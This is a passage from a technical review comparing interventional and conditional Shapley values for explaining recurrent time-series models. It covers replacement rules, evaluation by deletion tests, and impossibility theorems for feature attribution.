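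Some methods replace removed inputs with more plausible values. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replace a missing step with a one-step-ahead forecast from the model itself. They tested this on an LSTM trained on artificial series in which each value depends directly on the values one and three steps earlier. Those two steps correctly received the largest scores. But the replacement depends on the model, so the Shapley values of two networks trained on the same data are computed with different replacement values.

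*DynSHAP* (2026), a method for models that predict patients' survival, draws each missing step from a linear model based on the previous step. Both approaches fill gaps using only earlier steps. If a coalition includes the temperature at one o'clock but not at noon, the substitute for noon doesn't depend on the one o'clock reading, so the sequence can still jump between the two. The conditional game would use the readings both before and after the gap.

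All these games leave the events in their original order. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Shapley value then mixes the effect of an event's content with the effect of its position. In its example, a hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing if it comes before. A sequence of three hats, then a bag, then two worthless gloves is worth nothing in any coalition, so every Shapley value is zero, even though moving the bag to the front would make the sequence worth 9. OrdShap separates the two effects by averaging over reordered sequences as well as coalitions, but this requires running the network on even more sequences unlike its training data.

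### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what a program's inputs do to its output. Suppose $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and the inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. For the input $(1,1)$, the interventional values are $(\tfrac12,0)$. Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the conditional values are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, and $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the function ignores it.

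The argument for interventional Shapley values needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world. A program's inputs cause its output, and anyone can change one input without changing the others, even if the quantities they measure always move together. If an LSTM used only the last of 24 hourly temperatures, only that hour would have a nonzero interventional value. Conditional Shapley values would also give credit to earlier hours, because those help to predict the last one.

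Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that was never an input to the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index. When they added body mass index as a player, it received some of the credit and the other features received less.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same objection using two inputs that agree only some of the time. As a compromise, it proposes keeping the interventional game but restricting it to realistic inputs.

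### The case for conditional values

Defenders of conditional values reply that interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and show that someone can exploit it. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values of the two networks were similar.

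Defenders of the interventional value can reply that the second network does not respond to the entry for sex, so any discrimination comes through other features. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor could look for these substitutes in other ways, for example by checking which features correlate with sex. An auditor who relied only on the interventional value would still miss them.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a tree-based detector to find outliers among points with 20 features. All the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, except that in outliers the first five contradicted the rest. Interventional values failed to rank those five on top in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional values made far fewer errors. Interventional values mix features from different points, which creates new contradictions,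 so the detector flagged coalitions that contained nothing unusual. The interventional values are correct about the detector, because it does flag those mixtures, but they don't reliably show what is unusual about the input. A recurrent network that detects unusual sequences should have the same problem.

If a model predicts perfectly, its conditional game assigns each coalition the true probability of the outcome given the inputs kept. The Shapley values then describe how informative the inputs are, and they are the same for every perfect model. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with ten yes/no features by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these models agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten features.

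Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition depends on whether someone wants to understand a model or the data. Their example of understanding a model is a lender's prediction of default. They replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the features' averages, in the order of their Shapley values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable because, for a linear model, an interventional value is exactly the change in the score that the replacement produces.

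In their example for the data, the researchers searched for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional values found more of these genes when the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. Interventional values also did better after the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

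Papers and software still differ on which definition to use, so the label "SHAP value" alone doesn't show whether a value is interventional or conditional. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional view as dominant in recent work, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional one as standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use interventional values by default. The *shapr* (2025) package specializes in conditional values, has a separate method for time series, and advises against assuming that features are independent.

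Interventional or baseline values are better suited to identifying which events a particular recurrent network responded to. Their weakness is that many of the outputs they average come from sequences the network will never receive in use.

### Replacement rules in trained forecasters

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the choice of game matters for trained networks. They changed their standard game in one respect at a time. They replaced the training averages with either random draws from the data or a Gaussian model conditioned on the same feature at other time steps, or they replaced the squared error with the forecast itself. The table shows how far, in time steps, each change shifted the average position that influenced each LSTM.

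| Data set | Random draws | Conditional replacement | Forecast instead of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Electricity transformer | +0.4 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Exchange rates | −0.1 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

With 32 antithetic pairs, sampling error moved these averages by at most 0.04 steps. In five of the six cases, changing the replacement moved them at least ten times as far as sampling error did for the same network.

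Zhao and colleagues consider the results stable because eight of nine combinations of data set and network stayed within about one step under conditional replacement. The exception is the LSTM for exchange rates, where the shift changes the conclusion. Its average position of 14.3 suggested that it relied more on recent days, but a shift of $-3.0$ would bring the average to 11.3, close to that of an even spread.

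The choice of players can also make inputs more or less realistic. This may partly explain why the two noisy copies of one signal received 347% of their joint value with whole features as players, but about 104% with cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the coalitions differ and because removing a feature's whole history leaves one copy varying while the other stays flat, which almost never happens when the copies are so closely correlated. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons, but the 347% comes from full enumeration, so it isn't a sampling error.

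Replacement rules also affect tests of explanations. Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of their estimated Shapley values and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. They compared this ranking with leave-one-out, which scores each cell by removing it alone, and with PAX-TS. They did 27 runs, three for each combination of data set and network.

| Replacement for deleted cells | Shapley ranking beats leave-one-out | Shapley ranking beats PAX-TS |
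|---|---|---|
| Training average | 26 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Conditional average | 11 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Both rows used the same rankings and differed only in the values that replaced the deleted cells. The Shapley values came from a game with training averages, so the first test, like the one on loans, used the replacement that favored them. The advantage may disappear with conditional averages because they partly reconstruct the deleted cells from the remaining ones, though Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation open.

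The Gaussian model also fit some of the transformer data poorly, and its reconstructions there were sometimes worse than plain averages. But even without the transformer data set, the Shapley ranking beats leave-one-out in only five of 18 runs. A deletion test thus measures how well a ranking suits one replacement rule, and a good result may not carry over to another rule.

### What impossibility results imply for exact values

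Even with the right game and no sampling error, Shapley values can't answer some of the questions people use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone can use an input's attribution to work out how the output would respond to a change in that input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan.

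Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is efficiency, which here means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Interventional Shapley values, baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

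Suppose a test uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviors of the model near the input. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be its worst-case chances of being right when the first or the second behavior is the true one. Then

$$p_0+p_1\le 1,$$

which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of reasonable size, and that the baseline distribution includes values outside the range of changes in question.

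Two functions of a single input show why:

$$f(x)=\tfrac x2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac34\bigr).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at $x=0$ and $1/2$ at $x=1$, so with a baseline of zero the input $x=1$ has an exact Shapley value of $1/2$ for both functions. But a slight increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The Shapley value compares the output at the input with the output at its replacement, so it contains no information about the slope at the input. The general proof similarly keeps the function fixed near the input and changes it farther away to give the attribution any desired value.

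In a fraud detector, a positive Shapley value for a transfer's amount therefore doesn't mean that a larger transfer would have raised the score, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the network ignores the amount. Computing the values more accurately wouldn't change this, because the theorem already assumes that they are exact.

Beyond worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested feedforward and convolutional networks trained on eight standard data sets. SHAP values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The SHAP values were estimates, so sampling error may have contributed to this result. None of the networks was recurrent.

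Exact values still correctly divide the output relative to a stated replacement, despite the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply if the models are known to be simple. In a linear network, for instance, dividing an input's value by its distance from its baseline gives the slope. The proof doesn't cover conditional values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

Questions about changes to an input have more direct answers. The gradient is reliable for a small enough change, and the network can be run on the changed input for a larger one. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with a probability above 90%, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, provided that the output never changes faster than the inputs. The small LSTM used for the earlier time estimates could run these evaluations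 in about a tenth of a second. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach suits the features of one event better than all the cells of a long sequence.
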